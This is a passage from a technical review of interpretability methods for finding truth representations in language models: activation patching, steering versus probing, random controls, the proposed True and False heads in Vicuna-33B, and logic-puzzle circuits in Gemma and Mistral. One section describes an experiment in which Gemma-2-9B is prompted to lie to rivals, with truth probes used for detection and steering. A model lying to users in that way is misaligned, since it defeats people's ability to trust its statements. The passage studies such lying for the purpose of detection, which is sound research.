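No input to the toy network produces the hidden values $(3, 2, 1)$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching commonly produces such unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found such departures with three popular methods. A departure is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead badly if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not.

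Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how much this matters by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every prompt in the test set. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successful interventions relied on planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. On a grammar task where GPT-2's own signal was strong, DAS rarely relied on them, which suggests that it uses whichever route is easier.

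Checking whether a patched state looks natural did not help. On the pronoun task, by the two most direct measures of distance, patched states were closer to natural ones when the success relied on a planted pathway than when it was genuine.

The results from unmodified models are more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relying on neurons outside their normal range. But when every neuron in the planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, Liu and Chen's check caught at most 2.6% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention. This is a serious gap for research on attention heads, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of DAS inside the network arise mostly through attention.

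### Steering, and how it compares with probing

Steering adds a fixed vector, usually a direction multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model runs. The result shows how moving activations along that direction can affect the model, but not whether the model's own activations vary along it or whether such variation has the same effect. At a minimum, adding and subtracting the vector should have opposite effects.

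Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that failed this test. It separated prompts about gains and losses already settled from prompts about those still open, including prompts it had not been fitted on. This distinction affects how much risk people take. They then steered along the direction while the model chose wagers of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered. Steering also barely changed the model's answers when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, so the direction may just be a poor way to manipulate something the model does use.

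A direction can be excellent for reading truth from a model's state but poor for steering the model. Suppose one entry of the state is truth plus noise, and another is only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the truth. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first entry, so steering along the probe's direction applies half of the push to an entry that contains only noise.

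Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how large the difference is in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a continuous family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the states vary among statements of the same kind. A small $\lambda$ makes the direction correct for this variation, as a good probe does. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of the averages.

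A stronger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, to measure truth about the world, and Yelp reviews to measure sentiment. Across both concepts and all three models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for probing.

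For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference towards the true answer only 21–64% as much as the plain difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain a more extreme failure. They studied probes for continuous quantities, fitted by minimising the squared error. If one splits the model's activity into directions that vary independently of each other, the probe's weight on each direction is

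$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Without the penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns a trivial covariance into a huge weight. A direction with variance 4 and covariance 0.4 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to about 0.01.

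Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth. They took the activation's component along one direction from a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1980s, patched it into a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, and measured how far the predicted decade was from the first person's. The probe without regularisation fitted its training data best, but patching along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as not patching at all. A regularised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and DAS reduced it to 6.4.

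They found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could calculate the correct output after every intervention:

| Direction in the small transformer | Error when reading | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without regularisation | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regularised probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

A probe can perform well on new data even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. In the small transformer, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the regularised one, even on new data, but interventions along its direction had almost no effect. Testing on held-out data did reveal the bad probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

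The mathematics behind these results does not cover classifiers, and truth probes are usually classifiers. Emneby and colleagues also used interventions to choose the strength of the penalty, so regularisation does not remove the need for a causal test. Their patches along low-variance directions change the state very little. This shows that the model's ordinary variation along those directions has no effect, but a much larger change might have one.

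Jayabahu's game provides a third comparison. Jayabahu prompted Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, steered it at layer 32, and counted its truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. Across the range of steering strengths, the direction from the probe trained only on allies moved the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93%. The direction from the probe trained on both groups moved it only from 37% to 52%, although that probe was better at detecting the truth. In the model trained by reward, steering along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

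The evidence doesn't establish that the model uses the first direction to represent truth. Each push was the same in every conversation, so a push towards the answer "1" makes the model more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. Jayabahu observed such opposite changes in versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit. These changes fit a simple bias towards one answer as well as they fit a truth-value representation.

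### Why random controls are necessary

Almost any disturbance changes a network's output somewhat, so an effect means little until researchers compare it with that of an arbitrary change of the same size. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. On questions where the models had been wrong and unsure, the share of answers such as "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the change was specific to the chosen direction.

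In the same experiment, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that a model sometimes got right on other attempts. The random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections don't show that steering recovered suppressed knowledge.

Claims about particular heads, such as the True and False heads reported in Vicuna-33B, need the same comparison. If removing five chosen heads lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, but removing five random heads from the same layers typically lowers it to 72%, the chosen heads matter only slightly more than random ones. One random set is too few, since it might include an important head or five unimportant ones. If removing the chosen heads lowers accuracy more than removing any of 99 random sets does, a randomly chosen set would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

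A random direction is too easy a comparison for one found by DAS, because DAS training searches a vast number of candidates for one that works. As a harder control, Liu and Chen ran DAS again but excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal. On the pronoun task, with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, this restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through those pathways.

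### What each experiment licenses one to say

- If a probe works on held-out statements, the chosen layer contains information that separates the true ones from the false ones. To say that the probe reads truth and not, for instance, the expected answer, researchers need test items on which the two disagree.
- If ablating a component changes the answer more than ablating random ones does, the model's behaviour on those prompts depends on that component. If nothing changes, the model can manage without it, but may still use it when it is there.
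- If copying a clean state into a corrupted run restores the answer, that state carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to produce it. The difference may include more than truth value.
- If copying a corrupted state into a clean run destroys the answer, the answer depends on that state and no backup fully replaces it.
- If patching along a learned direction changes the answer, the direction can control the output. The claim that the model normally works this way also needs a comparison with the whole state and evidence against a hidden pathway.
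- If steering changes the answer, a push of that size along that direction can influence the model. To say that the direction represents truth, researchers must show that the effect follows the truth of the statement and is not a general preference for one answer.

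## The True and False heads found in Vicuna-33B

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the most specific claim that individual attention heads represent truth values. They studied Vicuna-33B, a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations, which has 3,120 attention heads (60 layers of 52). They called two of these True heads and two others False heads, and concluded that the model uses them to judge whether statements are true. They tested this by intervening on the heads in short artificial puzzles, but for ordinary sentences they tested only whether truth values could be decoded from the heads.

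### Generalized Associative Recall

The puzzles belong to a synthetic benchmark called Generalized Associative Recall (GAR), which combines two older tasks. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "H 1 C 4 M 7" and must produce "4" when it sees "C" again. In knowledge recall, it must complete "A dog is a kind of" with "animal". Most GAR items require both information from the prompt, as in the first task, and information stored in the model's parameters, as in the second.

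One item, adapted from the published examples, has three premises: "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. Tom has a car." The model has to say whether it follows that Mary has a kind of animal. To reach the right answer, "Yes", it must find the premise about Mary and recall that dogs are animals. The other two premises are distractors. If the statement were "Mary has a kind of fruit", the right answer would be "No", even though John has an apple. "True" in GAR therefore means true given the premises and some general knowledge.

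A program generates the items from seven sets of relations, such as what kind of thing something is, what people use it for and which country a city is in. It can make an item harder by replacing a name with a description. For example, "The girl has a kind of animal" requires the model to connect "girl" with "Mary" and "animal" with "dog". Other variants negate the statement or change the word order. These choices produce 384 tasks with 4,608 items. Half of the tasks ask for a missing word and half for "Yes" or "No".

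Ni and colleagues tested ten models. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, but scored below 40% on the hardest tasks, which negate the statement and replace both the name and the object with something related. In 79 of the 100 wrong completions the researchers read, GPT-4 had recalled a fact about the wrong object, such as answering "fruit" where the answer was "animal". The other 21 were synonyms such as "pet", which the researchers say can count as correct, so the score slightly understates what GPT-4 could do.

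These scores, and the "fundamental deficiency" that Ni and colleagues inferred from them, describe older models, from 2023 and 2024. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, which reason at length before answering, clearly outperformed earlier ones on puzzles about family trees and general graphs. Nobody seems to have published GAR scores for these newer models.

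### From the premises to "Yes" or "No"

To find the circuit, Ni and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching on each component. It is much faster than patching the components one by one, but less exact. At each step they decided by hand whether to trace a head's query, key or value. They chose eight tasks that Vicuna-33B already did well, five with a missing word and three with a yes/no answer. They report no circuit faithfulness score, so we don't know how well the model would do with these components alone.

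In the example about Mary's dog, the circuit gathers information at two words of the statement, "animal" and "Mary". At "animal", relating heads, which attend between words with related meanings, attend back to "dog". Other heads have already copied information about Mary to the position of "dog", so the residual stream at "animal" now contains information about both Mary and the dog. At "Mary", a relating head attends to the earlier "Mary" in the premises, and an induction head attends to "dog", the object that went with that name. The residual stream at "Mary" therefore also contains information about both.

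In "Mary has a kind of animal", a True head compares a query from "animal" with a key from "Mary". Both contain Mary and the dog, so the head attends strongly from "animal" to "Mary". In "Mary has a kind of fruit", the relating heads connect "fruit" with the apple, and so with John. The False heads respond to the resulting mismatch, in which the query contains John and the apple while the key still contains Mary and the dog.

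Both kinds of head write their signal to the residual stream at the last word of the statement. In two of the three yes/no circuits, an MLP block in layer 15 processes the signal, head 32.21 copies it to the end of the prompt, and an MLP block in layer 36 raises the logit of "Yes" or "No". The third circuit, for a task about what things are used for, also ends in the layer 36 MLP block but reaches it through five other heads.

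The True heads are 14.18 and 14.46, and the False heads are 15.51 and 14.0. They are less consistent across tasks than their names suggest. Only 14.18 appears in all three yes/no circuits. Each False head appears in two, and 14.46 appears in only one. Head 14.1 also appears in two but isn't one of the four.

The True heads also contribute when the model has to supply a missing word. Each prompt includes a solved example, and head 14.18 is active on that example in all three circuits for statements without a negation. Its signal affects how the model completes the next statement through several later heads. The word "Yes" never occurs in these prompts, so this reuse is some evidence that the head does more than prepare that word.

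Ni and colleagues define a head's activation as the largest attention weight it gives to any token except the marker at the start of the text. They exclude that marker because heads that find no match attend to it by default. Elsewhere, a head's activation usually means the vector it outputs. An activation of 0.9 here means that the head attends strongly to some other token, but not necessarily that it copied much from there. For 96 random yes/no items, they plotted the average activation of the True heads against that of the False heads, and the two averages separated true statements from false ones well.

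### Forcing the heads on and off

Ni and colleagues first intervened on the earlier heads in the circuit. In what they call a strong intervention, they set a head's attention weight to 1 on the token it was supposed to attend to and to 0 on every other token. On yes/no tasks, doing this to the relating and induction heads brought Vicuna-33B close to the accuracy of Llama-3-70B, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. But the researchers have to know which premise matters before they can force a head to attend to it, so the intervention gives the model part of the solution.

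The researchers were aware of this problem and also tried a weak intervention, which uses attention weights the model has computed itself. For each head, they found the other head in the model whose weights came closest to the desired pattern and copied those weights. This also raised accuracy, though by less. It avoids imposing an artificial pattern, but the researchers still need to know the right pattern to choose the replacement.

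They then intervened on the True and False heads themselves, forcing the True heads and knocking out the False heads when the right answer was "Yes", and doing the reverse when it was "No". Across three of the tasks on which they had found the circuits, this raised average accuracy by 17 percentage points in Vicuna-7B, 14 in Vicuna-13B and 6 in Vicuna-33B. The smaller gain in the largest model is unsurprising, since its accuracy on these tasks was already high.

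This experiment shows that the heads can push the answer in the intended direction, since an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to raise accuracy in all three models. But the researchers used the right answers to decide which heads to force, so the gain doesn't measure how well the heads judge statements on their own. The heads might also only promote the words "Yes" and "No". One could check this by asking "Is it false that Mary has a kind of animal?" while forcing the True heads. The model should become more likely to answer "No" if those heads represent the truth of the statement about Mary, and "Yes" if they only promote that word. Ni and colleagues do not report such a test.

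For the opposite experiment, they drew 500 yes/no items at random from the whole benchmark. Vicuna-33B answered 330 of these correctly, or 66%, so the eight tasks behind the circuits show the model at its best. On the 330, they forced the wrong heads and knocked out the right ones:

| Original answer | Items | Answers reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 118 | 63 | 53% |
| No | 212 | 68 | 32% |
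| Total | 330 | 131 | 40% |

Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. This test covers far more tasks than the first, which is a strength, but the result is hard to interpret. Every answer was correct at the start, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if the intervention had only confused the model into guessing, and to 0% if it had fully controlled the answer. The first experiment makes pure confusion less likely, at least on its three tasks.

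The other 199 answers did not change, even though the heads for the right answer were off and the heads for the wrong answer were fully on. The model must have other ways of reaching its answer on many of these items. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it doesn't show whether the model needed the heads that were turned off or whether the forced heads overwhelmed a signal from elsewhere.

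### Reading the heads on natural sentences

To find out whether the four heads matter outside GAR, Ni and colleagues used two existing datasets. Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) tests whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A premise might be "A woman is playing a violin on stage", in which case "A woman is making music" follows and "The woman is asleep" contradicts it. They removed the neutral cases, where the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. The other dataset, Geometry of Truth, tests whether statements about the world are true, such as which country a city is in.

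They ran Vicuna-33B on each item and recorded the activations of the four heads, which gave four numbers per item. A small neural network with 32 hidden units then learned to predict "true" or "false" from these numbers. For SNLI they trained it on 3,000 examples and tested it on another 3,000. For Geometry of Truth they used cross-validation within each subset. The results, with the accuracy of two full models for comparison, were:

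| Test set | Classifier on four heads | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.07% | 91.00% | 96.80% |
| Cities and countries | 84.29% | 80.35% | 89.97% |
| Spanish–English translations | 96.61% | 97.18% | 98.02% |
| Companies | 85.33% | 88.42% | 90.08% |
| Assorted facts | 76.27% | 72.97% | 80.70% |
| Average of the four Geometry of Truth subsets | 85.63% | 84.73% | 89.69% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Ni and colleagues found these heads on puzzles about invented owners of apples and dogs, so it was far from certain that four attention weights would also separate true from false statements about real companies. The classifier learned from many labelled examples of each dataset, while Vicuna-7B saw one example in its prompt, which makes the comparison between them less impressive.

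The classifier is a probe, and Ni and colleagues did not intervene on the model for either dataset, so Vicuna-33B might use entirely different components to determine whether a city is in a given country.

Training a new classifier for each dataset can also hide a failure. Suppose a strong response from head 14.18 accompanied true statements about cities but false ones about companies. Each classifier would learn the rule for its own subset, and both could score well. The table would look the same even though the heads had no fixed meaning. The paper describes the activation patterns as robust across datasets, but supporting that claim would require training a classifier on GAR alone and applying it unchanged to the other sets, and the paper reports no such result.

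Ni and colleagues used only four of the twelve Geometry of Truth subsets. They left out two because the full Vicuna-33B was not reasonably accurate on them. They left out number comparisons such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" because earlier research attributes these to MLP blocks. This in effect accepts that the four heads do not evaluate the truth of every kind of statement. They left out the remaining four subsets, which contain negated sentences or join two statements with "and" or "or", because they considered these logical operations beyond the scope of their analysis.

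Would the reading of these heads be useful to someone who already has the model's answer? The classifier was less accurate than Vicuna-33B itself on every test set, so it could help only by disagreeing with the model in the right places. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. On SNLI the model is wrong 3.2% of the time and the classifier 12.9%. If both figures apply to the same items and the two never make the same mistake, the model is at fault in

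$$\frac{3.2}{3.2 + 12.9} \approx 20\%$$

of the disagreements. The same calculation for Geometry of Truth gives about 42%. These are upper limits, because any shared mistakes would lower both figures. A 20% chance of error would still be a useful warning about a model that normally errs on 3.2% of items, but the paper doesn't report how the errors overlap.

### Truth, or a match between two pairs?

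The circuit suggests that a True head simply responds when the pair at one word matches the pair at another, and a False head responds when the pairs differ. In the yes/no examples that Ni and colleagues print, the statement is true exactly when the pairs match. The same may hold for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", with the model's stored knowledge replacing the premises. A match detector could therefore do well on all the Geometry of Truth subsets in the test.

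Negated sentences can help show whether a head tracks truth or only whether the terms in a sentence match. "Paris is not in Spain" is true, but Paris and Spain don't match. The excluded subsets contain sentences like this, so leaving them out removed the most informative part of the dataset.

When the model has to complete a negated statement in a GAR task, the solved example in its prompt is also negated, along the lines of "Mary doesn't have an apple". That sentence is true given its premises, yet in both GAR circuits for such tasks the False heads are active on the solved example and the True heads do not appear. The heads seem to respond to the mismatch between Mary and the apple regardless of the word "doesn't".

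The False heads may be correctly marking the embedded claim "Mary has an apple" as false while other components handle the negation. Both circuits include a head, 24.27, that attends to "not". This is a reasonable defence of the name, but it limits what a user could learn from the heads. Someone checking a paragraph of reasoning wants to know whether whole sentences are true, and a monitor that applied the GAR rule directly would flag every correct denial.

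A check for matching numbers can miss an arithmetic error. If a solution miscalculates 5 + 8 as 16 and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the two numbers agree, so the check finds nothing wrong. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes "consistency heads", which respond to whether the numbers in a worked solution agree on the surface. The researchers took prompts with the same error in both places and replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from prompts where only the calculation was wrong, an error the model can detect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this substantially changed how often the model noticed errors. So in that model, a few heads that compare numbers influence a judgement about correctness, although matching numbers are only a rough guide to it.

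### The missing comparison with random heads

Ni and colleagues do not report results for other heads. For the interventions, they could have forced attention between the same two words in randomly chosen heads of layers 14 and 15. For the classifier, they could have trained the same small network on many random sets of four heads from those layers. The second comparison would have taken little extra compute, because every run of the model already computes the attention weights of all 3,120 heads. Without it, we can't tell whether 87% on SNLI is far above what four ordinary heads achieve or about the same.

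Studies of other models disagree about whether the choice of attention heads matters. *HalluTracer* (2026) trained a separate probe on every attention head in three models to detect false statements. Heads in the same layer differed little, with a standard deviation in AUROC of less than 8% of the average. If the average were 0.75, most heads would be within about 0.06 of it. If heads differ this little, it hardly matters which ones are chosen. However, these figures come from the probes' own training data, and the heads may differ more on new statements.

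*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found a much more uneven distribution across heads when detecting answers that depart from the text a model was given. A classifier that used attention weights from every head relied mainly on about 5% of the heads, and most heads performed poorly alone. Ni and colleagues also used attention weights, so this is the closer comparison, and it suggests that four random heads would do worse than the chosen ones. But 5% of the heads in Vicuna-33B would be 156, so if the proportion is similar there, the four named heads could be better than most and still be only a few of many that carry the same information.

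### Similar heads and stricter tests

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, show how to test, without training a new classifier, whether heads transfer. They studied prompts that list several items and ask for the one of a certain kind. In Llama-70B they found "filter heads", whose queries at the end of the prompt encode the kind of item requested. They copied these queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. The transfer succeeded if the model then chose the fruit in the new list.

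The heads found on categories of objects succeeded in 86% of cases on that task and in 84% when the model had to pick people by profession. Success fell to 58% for landmarks in a given country, 50% for nationalities and 4% for rhyming words. Because success is measured by the model's output, these figures show on which tasks the same heads can direct its behaviour. An equivalent test of the True heads would be to copy their output from a true statement about a city into a run on an SNLI contradiction and check whether the model's answer changes to "Yes".

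Even if intervening on the heads changed the model's answer, the experiment would need a control. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as adding and subtracting times. Five heads in a Qwen model passed several tests. Removing them damaged time arithmetic much more than other tasks, and the type of task could be decoded from their output. Restoring the most important head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

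Quirke then copied that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition by 1.21. Copying a state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the first result does not show that the head carries the instruction to add. The patch had brought over general features of the source prompt, and the operation made no visible difference. For the True heads, the corresponding control would be to copy their output from another false statement. If that also made the model say "Yes", the effect would have nothing to do with truth. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and found no head that clearly carried a computation from one prompt to another.

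Ni and colleagues found True and False heads in three sizes of Vicuna and called them universal on that basis. Vicuna-7B has two True and three False heads, and Vicuna-13B has two True and four False. But all three models come from the Llama family and had similar fine-tuning, and the researchers used the same method to find the heads in each and tested them on the same three tasks. Nobody appears to have published a search for the same mechanism in a newer family of models.

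Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, found heads in GPT-2 small that they call Truth Heads, but these copy a word from the prompt. The prompts have the form "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", and the heads attend to the word "true" and copy it. GPT-2 small cannot coherently answer whether dogs have four legs, so there is little reason to think its heads judge facts. Other heads, called Negative Truth Heads, suppress the word they attend to, which helps when the prompt describes the two statements as opposites. Saraipour and Zhang also extended their two simpler formats to newer models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. All of these prompts state whether statement A is true or false, whereas the True heads in Vicuna-33B respond to statements that nobody has labelled.

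## How models work out truth values in logic puzzles

To say whether a statement follows from a set of premises, a model first has to find the relevant premises. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, traced this process in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B. One of their puzzles has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to determine whether C is true. The letters don't stand for anything, so the model can't use knowledge of the world to answer.

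Each prompt starts with four or six solved examples, so the model answers with a short proof in the same style: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." Choosing the first word is the hard part, because to write "A" the model must already have worked out that C depends on the rule about A and B, that D is a distractor, and that A is the fact that determines the answer. Whenever a model got an "or" puzzle wrong, its proof went wrong at the first word.

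Hong and colleagues therefore focused on the computation that leads up to this word. They did not trace how the large models produce the final "True", which comes after most of the proof has been written. Their circuit explains how a model picks the fact that decides a truth value, which is only part of working out the truth value of C.

### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model predicts the first word of the proof at the colon. The right rule and the right fact both have to influence the residual stream at that position. In Gemma-2-9B, this happens in four steps:

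1. At the letter C in the question, head 19.11 attends to the C in "A or B implies C". On average, more than 85% of its attention goes to the conclusion of the relevant rule. It writes information about this rule into the residual stream at the question's C.
2. At the colon, head 23.6 attends to the question's C and copies the information from there. It gives that position about half of its attention, some five times as much as any other.
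3. Head 26.12, also at the colon, attends to the facts. About 60% of its attention goes to the right one, "A is true".
4. Head 30.9 gives about 80% of its attention to the letter A itself, which makes "A" the likeliest first word.

These percentages leave out attention to the solved examples. Each step involves a family of similar heads. Hong and colleagues call the four families rule-locating, rule-moving, fact-processing and decision heads, and together they contain 13 of the model's 672 heads.

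To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers paired each puzzle with a copy that asks about E instead of C, so that the right first word is "D" instead of "A". They ran the model on the original puzzle but froze all the other attention heads to their activity on the copy. A score of 1 means that the model preferred "A" to "D" as strongly as in a normal run, and −1 means that it preferred "D" just as strongly. With every head frozen the score was −1, and with the 13 heads running normally it was 0.94. In Mistral-7B, a similar set of heads scored 0.98. Freezing any one family as well undid most of this:

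| Family | Heads in Gemma-2-9B | Score without them | Heads in Mistral-7B | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | −0.97 | 9.25, 9.26, 12.9, 14.24, 14.26 | −1.02 |
| Rule-moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | −0.40 | 13.11, 13.22, 15.8 | −0.99 |
| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | 0.17 | 14.26, 16.12, 16.14 | −0.25 |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | −1.11 | 17.25, 19.8, 19.9, 19.16 | −0.89 |

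The 94% doesn't measure the 13 heads' share of the model's computation, because the MLP blocks ran normally throughout. The two prompts are also identical up to the letter in the question, so whatever the model had already computed about the rules and facts was the same in both, and the test couldn't show whether it mattered. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and define their circuit as the part that responds to the question.

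### What each change to the puzzle isolates

Researchers can also study how a head works by changing the letter in the question and patching the head's query, key or value separately. Patching the query of head 19.11 had a large effect, so the question determines where this head attends. For head 23.6, only patching the value mattered. This head attends to the same place whatever the question is, but the information there changes, as expected of a head that only moves information. Heads 26.12 and 30.9 both depend on their queries, so this test alone doesn't distinguish them.

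A second change reverses the order of the rules without changing the correct answer. A head that finds the rule by matching the letter C should attend to the wrong place if its keys come from the reordered prompt. Patching the keys in the rules section did the most damage for heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12. Three of these are among the four rule-locating heads the researchers had already identified. Pairs of heads share keys in this model, so attributing the effect to one head in each pair depends partly on where the heads attend.

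The third change swaps the truth values, making A false and B true, so the right first word becomes "B". Because the letters and rules stay in place, only a component sensitive to the words "true" and "false" can respond. Heads 26.12 and 23.13 both did. The researchers had left 23.13 out of the circuit because they missed it when they changed the question. Head 27.15 also seemed to pass on information that depended on the truth values, but they lacked the resources to check what it does. The list of 13 heads is therefore incomplete for truth values, the information that matters most here.

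### A truth value that decides where a head attends

To test the effect of swapping truth values in Mistral-7B, Hong and colleagues patched keys in the facts section and scored the result from 0 (the original answer stays) to 1 (the answer switches fully to the new one). Only one key, shared by four heads in layer 16, stood out, with a score of about 0.34. Those four include two of the fact-processing heads. Patching the decision heads' keys had little effect, so these heads do not directly rely on the truth values in the prompt.

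The truth values reach the decision heads by another route, probably through the heads' queries. Patching the query of decision head 19.8 at the colon gave a score of about 0.28. The likely sequence is that the word "true" makes the fact-processing heads attend more strongly to "A is true", and the information they copy to the colon then becomes part of the decision heads' query, which makes those heads attend to the letter A.

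If this is right, no single head in Mistral carries the truth value of C, or even that of A, from the facts section to the answer. By the time the decision heads run, the truth value has become a choice of which letter to attend to. That letter may belong to a false statement. If the rule were "A and B implies C", the deciding fact would be "B is false", and a correct proof would start with "B". A monitor that treated strong attention from a decision head as a sign of truth would get that puzzle wrong. In Vicuna-33B's True heads, by contrast, the strength of attention is itself supposed to indicate truth.

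Scores of 0.34 and 0.28 are also well below 1, so other components probably carry some of the information about truth values. One of those components could represent truth values more directly.

### Small transformers trained only on the puzzle

In all three large models, most of the circuit becomes active only after the question. Hong and colleagues call this lazy reasoning, because the models do little with the rules and facts until the question shows which ones are needed. The researchers had expected something different, based on small transformers they had trained from scratch only on a longer version of the puzzle. The smallest of these to solve every test item has three layers, each with three attention heads, and no MLP blocks.

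This small model begins to process the facts before it has located the relevant rule. At the answer position, its first two layers produce a candidate letter, one marked true if the rule contains "or" and one marked false if it contains "and". This candidate may belong to the wrong rule. The third layer identifies the letters that the queried conclusion depends on and selects the right one. In the puzzle about C, the first two layers might produce A or D, and the third would select A.

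Much of the evidence for this comes from probes, but the researchers also replaced the residual stream after the second layer with the one from a prompt in which "and" and "or" were swapped. The share of correct first words fell from 100% to about 71%, so the third layer uses what the first two compute.

When the question is about the simpler chain of rules, which has no "and" or "or", the small model's second layer works out the answer at the position of the queried letter, where a probe can read it with 97% accuracy, and the third layer mostly copies it. A direction in the second layer's output switches the model between this procedure and the one used for the other chain. Subtracting the direction during questions about the simple chain made the model give the correct first word for the other chain. Adding it during questions about the other chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention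 to the queried letter, but the model then usually failed to name the right letter for the simple chain, because the second layer had not computed that answer.

The comparison shows that a transformer can solve such puzzles perfectly without separating the steps, so the separation in Gemma and Mistral is a finding about those models and doesn't follow from the task alone. It doesn't show that large models reason in separate steps and small ones do not, because the models also differ in their training and in whether they have MLP blocks, and a three-layer model has little room for four consecutive steps.

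### Eleven rules and a one-word answer

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked for "True" or "False" straight away, so that a model could not start with a step such as "A is true" and leave the final evaluation for later. Their benchmark, PropLogic-MI, covers 11 rules of logic, such as double negation and De Morgan's laws. A one-hop item might state that A is true and B is false, then ask for the value of "not A or not B". A two-hop item first defines a new letter by such an expression, then combines it with another letter.

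The benchmark has two versions, one with the facts first and one with the expression first, each with 20,000 pairs of prompts. In nearly all pairs, the two prompts differ only in their stated facts, and this difference reverses the answer. Chen and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They first looked for the layers in which each part of the prompt matters. One layer at a time, they replaced the activity at all tokens of the facts, the expression or the query with an average over the prompt. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the wrong one. The replacement did the most harm in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression and late layers for the query. The order was the same in all four models and both versions of the benchmark, but the stages were closer together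 when the expression came first.

Some of this order is inevitable. The model has to produce its answer at the end of the prompt, so information from the facts must leave their tokens at some point, and after that the answer no longer depends on those tokens. The facts still came first in this order when the prompt listed them after the expression, which is more informative.

Patching single tokens had the largest effect at the words "True" and "False" in the early layers, at the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and at the last token of the query in the late layers. In the middle layers, the effect also moved from the truth value to mentions of the letter it belongs to, as if the model were attaching "true" to A. This shift was large in Qwen3-14B, smaller in Qwen3-8B, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, so Chen and colleagues' description of it as universal is too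 strong.

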